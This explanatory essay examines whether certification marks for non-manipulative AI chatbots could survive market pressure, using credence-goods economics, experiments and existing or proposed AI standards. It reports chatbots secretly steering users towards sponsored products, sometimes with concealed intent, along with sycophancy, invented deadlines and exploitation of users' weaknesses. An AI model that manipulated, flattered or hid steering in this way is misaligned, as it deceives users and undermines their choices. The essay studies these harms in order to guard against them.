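# Can certification of non-manipulative AI products survive market pressure?

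## What the mark would promise, and why users cannot check it

A certification mark is a seal that a company may put on its product once an outside body has found that the product meets a published standard. Shoppers know such marks from organic milk, fair-trade coffee and electrical goods. Several groups now propose one for artificial intelligence, to show buyers that a chatbot, shopping assistant or companion app does not manipulate its users.

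The proposal responds to the temptation to sell product placement inside chatbot conversations. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are expensive to train and run. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, point out that usage has outpaced revenue, which makes paid placement an attractive way to close the gap. Companies that refuse it and companies that accept it both want customers to believe they refuse, and customers cannot tell them apart. Both kinds of company therefore want the seal, and both will tell whoever awards it that it should be easy to get.

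### Manipulation and its neighbours

Manipulation here means influencing people by deceiving them, exploiting a weakness or bypassing their judgment, instead of giving them reasons. This is a working definition, since philosophers have not settled on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most proposed definitions into accounts based on bypassing reason, on trickery and on pressure, and finds clear cases that each one misses. For example, a definition that requires manipulation to be hidden excludes nagging and guilt trips, because the victim notices them. Joel Rudinow addressed this problem in 1978 by defining manipulation as influence that works either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. The working definition is close to Rudinow's, and it has to be about that broad to cover both a chatbot that lies and a chatbot that exploits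 someone's loneliness.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny. It also distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which removes options, and from nudging, which changes how options are presented. Chatbots raise two related concerns. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) defines it by the aim of pleasing the user, so a sycophantic answer may happen to be true. Addictive design covers features that keep people using a product more than they would choose to on reflection.

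Suppose a woman asks her fitness chatbot whether to pay $20 a month for its premium plan. In a persuasive reply, the chatbot tells her that the plan adds exercises for the knee injury she mentioned, that the free version covers everything else she does, and that the plan costs $240 a year. She can check all of this. In a manipulative reply, it reminds her that she once admitted to giving up on whatever she starts, says that people on the free version tend to drop out, and invents a discount that ends at midnight. In a sycophantic reply, it congratulates her on investing in herself because she is leaning towards paying, and would have praised her thrift if she were leaning against it. In an addictive reply, it answers her fairly but then reminds her that her 12-day streak will lapse unless she returns tomorrow, when it promises to reveal something surprising about her sleep.

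Manipulation has no clear boundary. A usage streak arguably exploits a weakness, and flattery that sells a subscription closely resembles manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats separating manipulation from legitimate influence as an unresolved difficulty, but anyone who writes criteria for a mark will have to draw that line.

The promise would cover how a product influences people, whatever the results. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always causes process harm, because it subverts a person's reasoning, but it may or may not cause outcome harm. The product manipulated the woman who bought the premium plan in a panic at five to midnight, even if her knee ends up better.

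### A quality that use does not reveal

Economists sort the qualities of goods by when a buyer can learn about them. Buyers can check a search attribute, such as the cut of a coat, before purchase, but they learn about an experience attribute, such as the taste of a wine, by using the product. Phillip Nelson drew that distinction in 1970. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added what economists now call credence attributes, which buyers cannot verify even after using the product.

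*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two uses of the term "credence good". In the first, buyers do not know what they need but can tell whether their problem went away, as with car repairs. In the second, buyers know what they want but never find out whether they got it, as with organic food or dolphin-safe tuna. A chatbot's price is a search attribute and its tone is an experience attribute, but its freedom from manipulation is mostly a credence attribute of the second kind.

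The best evidence comes from experiments by Salvi and colleagues, in which 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. On an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles higher, 22.4% of readers picked one, hardly more than the 20% expected by chance. With a chatbot told to push those titles, 61.2% picked one, and only 22.3% of the readers in that group reported any bias or steering. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its intent, the share who reported this fell to 14.6%, though fewer readers (40.7%) picked a sponsored title. A visible "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand did not significantly reduce the effect.

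Readers' satisfaction did not reveal the steering either. When offered a dollar in place of the book, readers whom the chatbot had tried to steer kept their choice about as often as everyone else. The stakes were low because the e-book was free, and some of what the chatbots said may have been good reasons to read it. Still, a fifth of the catalogue was sponsored, so a reader who chose a sponsored title could not tell from that alone whether the chatbot had steered them. The steering is visible only in a comparison of hundreds of people, which no customer can make.

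Asking people to watch for manipulation does not help much either. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) planted manipulative turns in conversations with 150 participants and gave them a way to flag what they saw. Four in five flagged nothing. Participants flagged sycophancy only 4.0% of the time but went along with it 77.0% of the time, more often than with any other pattern. People do notice some manipulation. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), large majorities rated manipulative agents as helpful, but in the financial scenarios 28.9% of those who dealt with one such agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being prompted. Users can catch nagging and crude sales pressure themselves, so the case for a mark rests on the manipulation they miss.

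The company knows what instructions it gave the model and what it trained the model to maximise, and it holds the logs, while the user sees one conversation. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes the same imbalance in billing. Providers often charge by the token, a word or fragment of a word, and a customer cannot tell whether "Damascus" took two tokens or four. Users who cannot check their bill are unlikely to be able to check whether a product was designed to manipulate them. Even the company may not know that its product is manipulative, because, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues note, manipulative habits can emerge from training without anyone having intended them. A seller may therefore make a false claim in good faith, so a certifier has to look for unintended manipulation as well as dishonesty.

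Finally, harm may come late or in amounts too small to complain about. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that low-level harm to individuals could add up to large-scale harm to society. If a million people follow a chatbot's advice and each pay slightly too much for insurance, their combined loss may be large even though none of them has lost enough to bother complaining.

### Why honest products leave the market

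When sellers know the quality of a product and buyers do not, bad products can drive out good ones. Akerlof (1970) made this argument about used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences wrote for the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared, gives a version with only two levels of quality, which is easy to illustrate with invented numbers.

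Suppose half of all chatbots are honest and half are manipulative. A subscriber who knew which kind she was getting would pay $20 a month for an honest chatbot and $8 for a manipulative one. An honest chatbot costs $16 a month to supply, while a manipulative one costs $5 because sponsors' commissions cover part of the expense. Both kinds would sell if subscribers could tell them apart. Since they cannot, there is a single price, and a sensible subscriber offers no more than the average value, (20 + 8) / 2 = $14. The honest company needs $16, so it leaves. Subscribers realize that only manipulative chatbots remain and lower their offer to $8. Honest companies could have stayed only if they made up at least two thirds of the market, which would have raised the average value to $16.

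The outcome is worse in Akerlof's own example, where car quality varies continuously. At any price p, the cars on offer are worth on average only three quarters of p to buyers, so nobody trades.

All this assumes that buyers are wary, but the book experiment suggests that many are not. Unwary buyers do not help the honest company. They would pay $20 for either chatbot, but the manipulative company can cut its price to $15 and still make a profit of $10 a month, while the honest one would lose money at that price.

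A truthful mark splits the market in two again, and the honest company can charge up to $20. Per subscriber, the mark is then worth up to $4 a month to the honest company and up to $12 to the manipulative one, which would otherwise sell at $8. Michael Spence, another of the 2001 laureates, showed that a signal separates good sellers from bad only if it costs the bad ones sufficiently more. Here, the mark would have to cost the manipulative company more than $12 and the honest company less than $4. A flat fee cannot do that, but a test might if manipulative products fail it or can pass only at great expense.

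The mark can also unravel in the same way as the market it was meant to repair, even while nearly three quarters of marked products are honest. Let m be the share of marked products that are manipulative. Subscribers who know m will pay 20 − 12m dollars. If certification costs $1 per subscriber, the honest company needs $17, so it gives up once m passes one quarter.

### What kept sellers honest in a laboratory

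A mark is only one possible safeguard, and Dulleck and colleagues compared four others. They recruited 936 students and divided them into groups of four buyers and four sellers, who traded for 16 rounds. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be minor or serious, and only the seller could tell which. A cheap remedy cost the seller 2 points and fixed only minor problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both kinds. A fixed problem was worth 10 points to the buyer, and anyone who did not trade received 1.6. Sellers set their own prices, and the obvious way to cheat was to supply the cheap remedy and charge for the expensive one.

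The researchers switched four safeguards on and off, which gave 16 versions of the market. Under liability, the seller had to supply a remedy that worked. Under verifiability, the seller had to charge for the remedy actually supplied. Reputation let buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds, and competition let them choose among all four sellers. The table gives efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers realised.

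| | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation | Competition | Reputation and competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability, no verifiability | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability only | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability only | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Standard theory had predicted that liability and verifiability would each be enough. Liability was. Verifiability on its own did nothing.

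The results give little support to the idea that reputation or competition will keep sellers honest. In the bare market, sellers gave the useless cheap remedy to 53% of the buyers with a serious problem. When buyers could recognise sellers, the share of buyers who traded rose from 45% to 63%, but the cheating rate barely changed, at 56%. Competition lowered prices and drew in still more buyers, but the cheating rate was 73%. Even so, 27% of sellers in the bare market treated their customers properly in every round, though nothing forced them to.

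The experiment imposed liability as a rule of the game, so sellers under it could not cheat and nobody had to prove anything to a court. Dulleck and colleagues concede that strict liability is hard to impose where a court cannot verify the outcome, and manipulation fits that description well. Buyers could use reputation more easily than chatbot users could, because they saw their earnings after each round and could infer that a seller had cheated them. But they had less to go on in another way, since they knew only their own history, and the researchers leave open whether shared information would have done more. A mark is one way of sharing information. Its usefulness would depend on whether it keeps manipulative products out, as liability kept out the useless remedy, or merely confirms that a company delivered what its paperwork describes.

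### The bodies behind a mark, and how marks fail

Sheldon (2016), in *Certification Mechanisms for Credence Attributes of Foods*, uses as an example the "dolphin-friendly" label on tins of tuna in the United States, which grew out of dealings between the tuna industry, the government and environmental groups. Shoppers cannot tell from the tuna how it was caught. In a fully developed scheme, three bodies act on their behalf. The standard owner owns the mark and writes the criteria for nets, waters and records. The certifier inspects boats and records against those criteria and grants or refuses the mark. The accreditation body checks whether certifiers are competent and independent. Some schemes merge these roles or leave one out. Often the tuna company chooses and pays its own certifier (the client-pays arrangement), which raises concerns about leniency.

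Sheldon also complains that fellow economists ask whether a label is true but assume buyers know which quality they need, even though an accurate label can certify the wrong thing.

A mark can fail through capture, dilution or label fraud, and each calls for a different remedy. Capture occurs when the certifier or the standard owner comes to serve the tuna companies instead of the people who rely on the label. Akerlof pointed to this risk in 1970, when he warned that institutions that arise to repair markets where buyers cannot judge quality can become harmful concentrations of power. Dilution occurs when the standard owner lowers or narrows the criteria without changing the logo, perhaps by no longer counting dolphins that die after release. Label fraud occurs when the certifier is honest and the criteria are sound, but a company prints the logo without permission or obtains it with doctored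 logbooks. One failure can lead to another, and a captured standard owner is the most likely to dilute its criteria. Better inspection catches fraud, but it does not help when a product honestly meets a standard that no longer means much.

To survive market pressure, a mark for non-manipulative AI products would have to remain both accurate and sought after by firms. Some years after its launch, products that carry it must still manipulate people less than comparable products without it, in ordinary use as well as under examination. Either condition is easy to meet alone, since a standard can avoid wrong certifications by being so strict that no firm applies, or attract applicants by being so loose that every firm passes.

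Even truthful certification may not make a better product profitable. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models two competing AI providers. Each can offer a more reliable product at a higher cost and, if it does, can buy certification that is truthful by assumption. Only some users understand the certificate. If too few do, the more reliable product is unprofitable, and both firms settle on low quality even when society would be better off with one reliable provider. The result is purely theoretical and concerns reliability, but the same reasoning applies to any hidden quality a certificate might describe, including non-manipulation.

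A long list of certified firms would not show that the mark is reliable either. In the example above, the mark was worth $12 to the manipulative company and $4 to the honest one, so the keenest applicants may be the firms that most need to look trustworthy. Economists call this adverse selection. If it is severe enough, certified products could be more likely to be manipulative than uncertified ones.

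## The certification schemes now proposed or running for AI

Companies can already obtain several marks and certificates for AI. The best-known ones cover a company's risk management, or a product's transparency, privacy, bias and reliability, but do not directly address manipulation. The schemes that come closest to addressing it exist only as plans.

### A certificate for the company's procedures

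The largest AI companies hold a certificate for how they manage their AI. It is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that the international standards organisations ISO and IEC published in December 2023. Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) considers the standard AI's first global trust mark. Certificate holders include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM, though some are certified for only parts of their AI operations.

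A company qualifies for ISO/IEC 42001 certification by assigning responsibility for AI, assessing risks, documenting decisions, monitoring performance and responding to problems. Private certifiers, not ISO, carry out the audits, and a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for them since 2025. The British Standards Institution became the first certifier to gain approval under the UK Accreditation Service's scheme, in January 2026.

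If the company behind the fitness chatbot applied, an auditor would ask who is responsible for the risk that the chatbot misleads customers, whether the company has assessed that risk, and how it handles complaints. A company with good answers could pass even if its chatbot still sometimes offered customers discounts that didn't exist. Bologa makes the same point about the current holders, writing that the certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. The certificate gives corporate customers useful evidence that an outsider has looked at how the company manages AI, but a subscriber learns little from it about how a chatbot will treat her.

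### Marks for products

IEEE, an engineering association that also writes technical standards, certifies products through its CertifAIEd programme, which covers transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. *AI Ethics Certification*, its brochure for applicants, lists four steps. First, the applicant and an authorised assessor agree on the scope. Second, they agree on which human values the product affects and how strongly, which determines the criteria. Third, the applicant collects evidence and writes a "Case for Ethics" document, while the assessor explains the criteria and comments on the evidence. Finally, a separate certifier reviews the documents, grants the mark and enters the product in a registry.

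The brochure mentions no step at which an outsider tests the product, so the result depends heavily on what the applicant submits. The fitness company is unlikely to submit the conversation in which its chatbot brought up the woman's past failures. IEEE nevertheless tells applicants that the mark indicates support for people's "autonomy and freedoms", which manipulation undermines. The transparency criteria might catch a chatbot that hides its sponsors, but none of the four headings refers to flattery or emotional pressure.

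The applicant pays, and IEEE says the price of full certification depends on size and scope. A cheaper option is a basic review by an assessor working alone, after which the company may list its product for $499 a year and the assessor may use a logo reading "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". IEEE states that this review does not meet the requirements for certification, but a shopper who sees the two logos may not realise this. Upgrading to the full mark costs $2,999, less the listing fee, and flat fees like these do not screen out manipulative companies.

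IEEE lists several hundred authorised assessors but publicises far fewer certified products. Its main example is the City of Vienna, the first city to earn the mark.

A newer branch of CertifAIEd covers products that children use. IEEE SA's *Responsible AI for Children* outlines an assessment that runs from governance and risk analysis through design to monitoring, updates and retirement. Its headings include age assurance and "common sources of hazards". None mentions manipulation, though an assessor could treat manipulative features as one of those hazards. IEEE SA calls the programme a product certification but also describes the assessment as groundwork for "potential certification", and it names no certified products.

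IEEE is also preparing a graded label. *IEEE Standards Association Announces Joint Specification V1.0* (2024) presented the plan, which combines CertifAIEd with two European frameworks and replaces pass or fail with grades. In April 2026 an IEEE working group approved the first draft of the resulting standard, P8000.1. It gives a system seven separate scores, including one for "human agency and oversight". IEEE intends to base a rating service and a certification programme on the standard.

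One of those European frameworks, written for the German engineering association VDE, defines a concept close to manipulation. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) defines "persuasive computing" as design that aims to stop users from judging for themselves. However, the framework's five values are transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability, and none of the titles of its 15 criteria mentions persuasion or nudging.

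IEEE has also addressed products that imitate empathy, such as companion apps, where a chatbot can easily exploit loneliness. IEEE 7014.1 makes 29 recommendations for these products, according to the Emotional AI Lab, a research group. As a recommended practice, it only advises developers, so buyers have no mark to look for.

Other organisations certify narrower groups of products. Panel Builder US's *UL Solutions Issues First Certifications Under AI Safety Testing Service* reports that the safety certifier UL Solutions has approved an energy management system and a smart-building platform under its UL 3115 criteria. Neither product is likely to use flattery to sell subscriptions. Digital Promise runs a Responsibly Designed AI certification for educational technology. Its *A Decade of Building Responsible Voice AI for Children* (2025) is by a developer whose reading software was among the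 first products certified.

The Swiss Digital Initiative developed the Digital Trust Label for ordinary consumers. The label applies to digital services in general and covers security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. The last category comes fairly close to covering manipulation, but a service can have a fair interface and still contain a chatbot that misleads people in conversation.

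### The case for certifying outcomes

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), which the Digital Trust Council published in July, makes the fullest recent argument for a new mark. It distinguishes responsible AI, which concerns procedures inside a company, from trustworthy AI, which concerns real-world results that outsiders can verify. Car buyers judge safety by tests of how a car performs and reports of what goes wrong on the road, rather than by the dealer's word. The Council complains that most AI assurance covers only how the company built the product.

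The Council applies Akerlof's argument about used cars to safety spending, which customers cannot see, and adds that investors have the same difficulty. It cites a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Publishing more information does not solve the problem, because a company that documents its product's weaknesses reveals them to competitors and potential plaintiffs, a risk it could avoid by keeping quiet.

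Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten existing instruments to find out whether any of them fills the gap. The ten included laws, voluntary guidelines, a technical benchmark, companies' own toolkits and three schemes already described (ISO/IEC 42001, CertifAIEd and the Digital Trust Label). They announced eight criteria, though the published table shows seven, and rated each instrument as strong, partial or none.

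Six of the ten instruments, including ISO/IEC 42001, received a rating of "none" for market signals, meaning results that buyers can recognise and act on. The EU's AI Act, Canada's assessment tool for government algorithms and CertifAIEd received "partial". Only the Digital Trust Label received "strong", because it offers consumers a recognised mark with documented value in procurement. None of the ten received "strong" for impact, and none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves.

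These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, based on published documents, and their paper argues for certification. The low rating for ISO/IEC 42001 is also debatable, since Bologa describes corporate customers being reassured by that certificate. It may be a useful signal to procurement departments but not to shoppers. A strong signal can also be inaccurate. The comparison has no criterion for manipulation, so the Digital Trust Label's top rating is not evidence that certified services manipulate people less.

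The Council wants independent bodies to examine AI systems in use and award marks in tiers. The lowest tier would rely on evidence that many responsible companies already produce, such as safety evaluations and incident records. Each higher tier would require stronger evidence of benefit. The proposal is modeled on LEED, a rating system for green buildings that adds up credits in categories such as energy, water and materials, and certifies buildings at four levels.

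Examining the system in use would help detect manipulation. In the book experiment, the steering came from instructions to push certain titles, so a test of the underlying language model without those instructions would have missed it.

Measuring outcomes is less helpful, because a survey would count a woman who bought a premium plan in a panic as a success if her knee recovered. Adding up credits is also risky, because a manipulative product might make up the points it loses for manipulation elsewhere. The Council proposes a minimum standard for risk beneath the tiers. A ban on manipulation would have to go there, so that no amount of benefit could offset a violation.

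### A Fairtrade label for AI

*A Voluntary Certification Mechanism for Public Interest AI* (2024) proposes a label modelled on Fairtrade. It was published by the Forum on Information and Democracy, which implements an intergovernmental partnership of more than 50 states. A product would either earn the label or not, which is easier for users to understand than a set of grades. The label would apply to AI systems that the public uses directly and to the companies that provide them.

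The Forum's proposal is more detailed than the others about who would do what. A non-profit organisation would own the standard, with half its representation from the Global South. Providers would first assess themselves, mainly to improve their own practices, and an accredited certifier would then examine them. They would pay the certifier, plus a fee to the standard's owner that larger companies might owe every year. Audits and public complaints would reveal breaches, and penalties would range from a warning to loss of the label.

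The Forum worries that industry representatives on the board might weaken the standard. But if they were excluded, a few powerful AI companies could boycott the label or start their own. As a compromise, the Forum suggests giving certified providers either an advisory role or one board seat without the power to block decisions.

Its minimum criteria for AI systems do not mention manipulation. They require a public-interest purpose, fair treatment of data sources, privacy protection, access for outside researchers and public participation in development. The criterion closest to addressing manipulation is a meaningful choice to opt out of tracking and personalisation, which would deny a manipulative chatbot some of the user data it could exploit. The Forum deliberately leaves out safety and risk management to keep the label narrow, and expects public participation to address them.

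The OECD advised the Forum to use niche standards that each address a single issue. This advice supports a mark for non-manipulation alone. Fairly Trained, a non-profit founded in January 2024, already takes this approach in AI. It certifies only that a company obtained its training data fairly, for example with the creators' consent.

### The plans that come closest to manipulation

Building Humane Technology, a public benefit corporation founded in 2024, hopes to offer a Humane AI certification. *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) describes the certification as a goal for developers and a sign that users could look for when choosing a model. It still appears to be only a plan. The organisation has set out eight principles, including respect for users' attention, meaningful choices, healthy relationships, and transparency and honesty. The principles cover much of what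 the fitness chatbot did wrong, including its use of the streak.

It has also built HumaneBench, which tests language models on 800 scenarios. In these tests, many models stopped following the principles when instructed to. According to the notes for *Scaling the Standards for Ethical AI with Erika Anderson and Andalib Samandari*, a Tech Can't Save Us podcast episode with two of the test's creators, other language models score the answers from minus one to one, and the team has checked those scores against human scoring. At least one company, Storytell.ai, runs the evaluations on its own product.

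Turning the benchmark into a certificate would require further decisions. Companies sell products that add their own instructions, memory and commercial aims to a model, so the model's good score would not automatically apply to the product. The eight principles are also broad enough that reasonable people can disagree about them. Andalib Samandari, one of the benchmark's developers, told Rumage that other cultures may want a humane AI to behave differently.

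*Truthful AI* (2021), an older proposal by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, suggests holding AI systems to a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where the system could feasibly have recognised this. The standard does not depend on whether a machine intends to deceive, which would be hard to establish. Some institutions would evaluate systems before release and others would judge their statements afterwards.

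Such a body could catch the invented discount that ends at midnight. It would not object to the chatbot reminding the woman that she once admitted to giving up on things, because that is true. A truthfulness certificate would therefore cover deception but not the exploitation of weaknesses. Evans and colleagues also feared that political interests might capture the evaluators and use them for censorship. That danger would be smaller for a body that checked only for sales pressure.

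The table compares the main schemes. "Not stated" means that the sources named in this section do not give the detail.

| Scheme | Object certified | Standard owner | Tester | Payer | Benefit of the mark | Sanction for breach | Products certified so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management of AI | ISO and IEC | Private certifiers | Applicant | Reassures corporate customers | Not stated | None, since it certifies companies |
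| IEEE CertifAIEd | Product, service or system | IEEE | Assessor, then a separate certifier | Applicant | Sets a product apart and builds trust | Not stated | Total not stated; Vienna is the main example |
| Responsible AI for Children | Products children use | IEEE | Not stated | Not stated | Reassures parents and schools | Not stated | None named |
| Digital Trust Label | Digital service | Swiss Digital Initiative | Not stated | Not stated | Consumer recognition, value in procurement | Not stated | Not stated |
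| UL 3115 | AI-based product | UL Solutions | UL Solutions | Not stated | Independent confirmation of safety | Not stated | First two named |
| Digital Trust Council proposal | AI system in use | Independent body | Independent body | Not stated | Advantage in procurement, investment and insurance | Not stated | None |
| Public interest AI proposal | AI system and its provider | New non-profit | Accredited certifiers | Applicant | Signal to users, preference in public procurement | Warnings, then withdrawal | None |
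| Humane AI plan | AI models or systems | Building Humane Technology | Not stated | Not stated | Helps users choose | Not stated | None |

Only the Humane AI plan would make manipulative behaviour a main focus of its testing. The Digital Trust Label and the planned IEEE grades have headings under which such a test could fit.

### Why proponents do not want to wait for the law

Supporters of certification say it can move faster than legislation. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that by the time a statute is in place, the market may have moved on to the next generation of systems. They fear a repeat of social media, where companies built businesses on engagement and governments responded only after the damage was done. In the meantime, a certifier could give buyers some basis for choosing between products. Under the Council's proposal, the law would still set the minimum, and certifiers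 would check for more. The Council cites a new Connecticut pilot for independent verifiers as a sign that legislators see the need.

The Forum also argues that a private label can apply wherever companies agree to use it, whereas national laws stop at the border and an international treaty needs a consensus that is hard to reach. The label could also operate in countries that lack the capacity to enforce a law on AI, or where people have reason to fear what the government would do with one. The EU strengthened the case when it postponed some of the AI Act's most demanding obligations for high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company, told Bologa that such rigid regimes struggle to keep pace with the technology and that standards had given his company some structure in the meantime.

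Even some supporters of certification think governments must first set its objectives. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), written by experts from universities, companies and non-profits, urges quick progress on certification but argues that standards bodies should not decide what society wants from AI. It warns that if governments do not set the objectives, certifiers will not know what to look for and buyers will be unable to compare certificates.

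## Writing a standard that a product can fail

A certifier can refuse the mark only if the standard prohibits behavior that a tester can detect. "The product respects its users' autonomy" doesn't help, because the company behind the fitness chatbot would readily agree to it. "The product does not advertise discounts that do not exist" is better, since a tester can check the next day whether the offer that was supposed to end at midnight is still available.

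The most concrete text so far is the *Consumer Finance AI Standard*, which the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports published in June 2026. It has nine principles, each with criteria, indicators and evaluation procedures. Principle 4 covers honesty and non-manipulation. It applies only to financial products, but most of it would suit a fitness app with few changes.

### What an outsider can check

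Principle 4 contains 19 indicators under five headings. By a rough count, someone with only test accounts and enough time could check 12 of them. A certifier would need internal access to the company to check the other seven.

| Heading in Principle 4 | An outsider can test | A certifier needs company records |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | All five indicators, such as keeping to a correct answer when the user gets annoyed | None |
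| Consistency across users | All four, such as giving optimists no rosier projections than anyone else | None, though one indicator requires accounts with a long history |
| Non-manipulation | Exploiting stated emotions, financial anxiety or past losses to sell | False urgency, scarcity and social proof; undisclosed steering towards higher-margin products; targeting of inferred weaknesses |
| Harmful inputs | Correcting false premises; warning without hedging | Defined procedures for users about to take a serious financial risk |
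| Company disclosure | None | How the company tested for sycophancy, how it fine-tuned the model, what it monitors after launch |

Without access to company records, a certifier can test quite thoroughly for sycophancy but only poorly for manipulation, which is awkward for a mark about manipulation. Three of the four indicators under "non-manipulation" depend on facts that only the company has. A tester can see a chatbot claim that most people in her position choose the premium plan, but she cannot check whether they do. She can see which savings account it recommends, but not which one earns the bank more. An invented deadline is the exception, though she has to come back after it passes to detect it.

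Two phrases in the text would need to change before anyone used it for a certification mark. Consumer Reports objects to steering people towards higher-margin products by framing, anchoring or defaults "without disclosure", which implies that disclosure makes the steering acceptable. But in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a visible "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the steering. The second phrase limits the non-manipulation criterion to influence that benefits the company or a third party. That makes sense in finance, but a fitness chatbot that frightened people into exercising for their own good would pass.

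One of the accuracy indicators requires a product to do at least as well as "established non-sycophantic benchmarks" but doesn't specify any. Whoever runs the scheme would have to choose the benchmark and the required score, and applicants will have their own preferences about both.

### A list of tactics or a test of effects

A standard can forbid specific tactics, or it can forbid any conduct that has a certain effect on people. A list of tactics is easy to apply, and companies know what it forbids, but they can also find ways around it. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a consumer law proposed on 11 November, would stop free trials from turning into paid subscriptions unless the customer actively agrees. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Digitalregeln*, a collection of expert comments, that the rule does not cover a trial that costs one euro. Chatbots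 make this problem worse because they write a new sales pitch for each customer and may come up with a tactic that nobody has listed.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act relies on effects. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if those techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

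The fitness chatbot probably does not violate this ban. It may well have distorted the woman's decision, but paying $240 a year for a plan she did not need is hardly significant harm. A mark that copied the wording of Article 5(1)(a) would therefore indicate to buyers little more than that the product is legal. The certifier would also have to show harm, which is difficult when the victims do not notice it.

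The Digital Fairness Act would combine a general test with a list of banned designs. Article 10(1) would forbid traders to design or run an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", with no requirement of significant harm (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). An annex lists designs that are unfair in all circumstances. Euronews counts ten, including false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Another article would ban any conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules, and a standard for a certification mark could usefully include a similar ban.

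None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the text, which would apply 12 months after it enters into force. On Busch and colleagues' timetable, all of it would bind companies by 2030 at the latest. In large cross-border cases, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The maximum fine from national authorities in such cases would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

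The combination has supporters outside the Commission. In May, before the proposal came out, the DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) called for both a stronger general clause and a longer blacklist. The same combination would suit a certification mark. The blacklist would settle easy cases quickly. For example, a product that invents a discount would fail without anyone having to measure whether users fell for it. The general clause would cover whatever the list missed.

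A measured effect on people's choices should not be enough to fail a product under the general clause, because good reasons also change people's minds. Telling the woman that the premium plan has exercises for her knee might sell more subscriptions than making her feel guilty. If a chatbot greatly shifts what people choose, the certifier has grounds to read the transcripts and the company's instructions to the model, and should base the verdict on what they contain.

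IEEE 7014.1, the recommended practice for products that imitate empathy, covers more of the subject than either law. It makes recommendations on nudging, emotional dependency, flattery that keeps people engaged and chatbots that impersonate the dead, from a product's first concept to its retirement. One theme in the Emotional AI Lab's summary is designing for wellbeing instead of time spent in the app. That is good advice, but a product cannot fail it until someone decides how much time is too much and who measures it. The Lab, whose director chaired the working group, presents the document as something companies can "audit against". Because the document only gives advice, a standard owner could take topics from it but would still have to write the criteria.

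### What gets the mark, and whether it comes in grades

Criteria can apply to how a company works, as in ISO/IEC 42001, or to how its product behaves. Principle 4 sensibly includes both. Whether a product earns a mark should depend on how the product behaves. Certifiers should use records to test claims they can't check by talking to the product, such as whether an option it calls a "popular choice" is popular.

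An underlying model's good test result would not automatically carry over to the products built on it, as with HumaneBench scores. Consumer Reports writes about "the product" throughout, and the AI Act and the Digital Fairness Act likewise concern the system or interface that people encounter. Testing models would still be far cheaper than testing every app, because a handful of models underlie thousands of products. Companies that build on a certified model might qualify for a shorter test, as a car maker benefits from buying approved brakes.

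The standard then has to define the product narrowly. The name "FitCoach" is too vague if the app, the website and the voice assistant run on different instructions. A certificate should list the version, the model, the channels people use to reach the product and the countries where the company sells it. Otherwise a company can submit its least manipulative version and put the logo on every version.

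Grades are more contentious. The Digital Trust Council wants tiers, while the Forum on Information and Democracy wants a pass-or-fail label. Tiers give companies that already pass some reason to improve. But a bronze medal for non-manipulation would seem to mean that the product manipulates people a little, and shoppers who see the logo on a phone screen are unlikely to look up the difference between bronze and gold.

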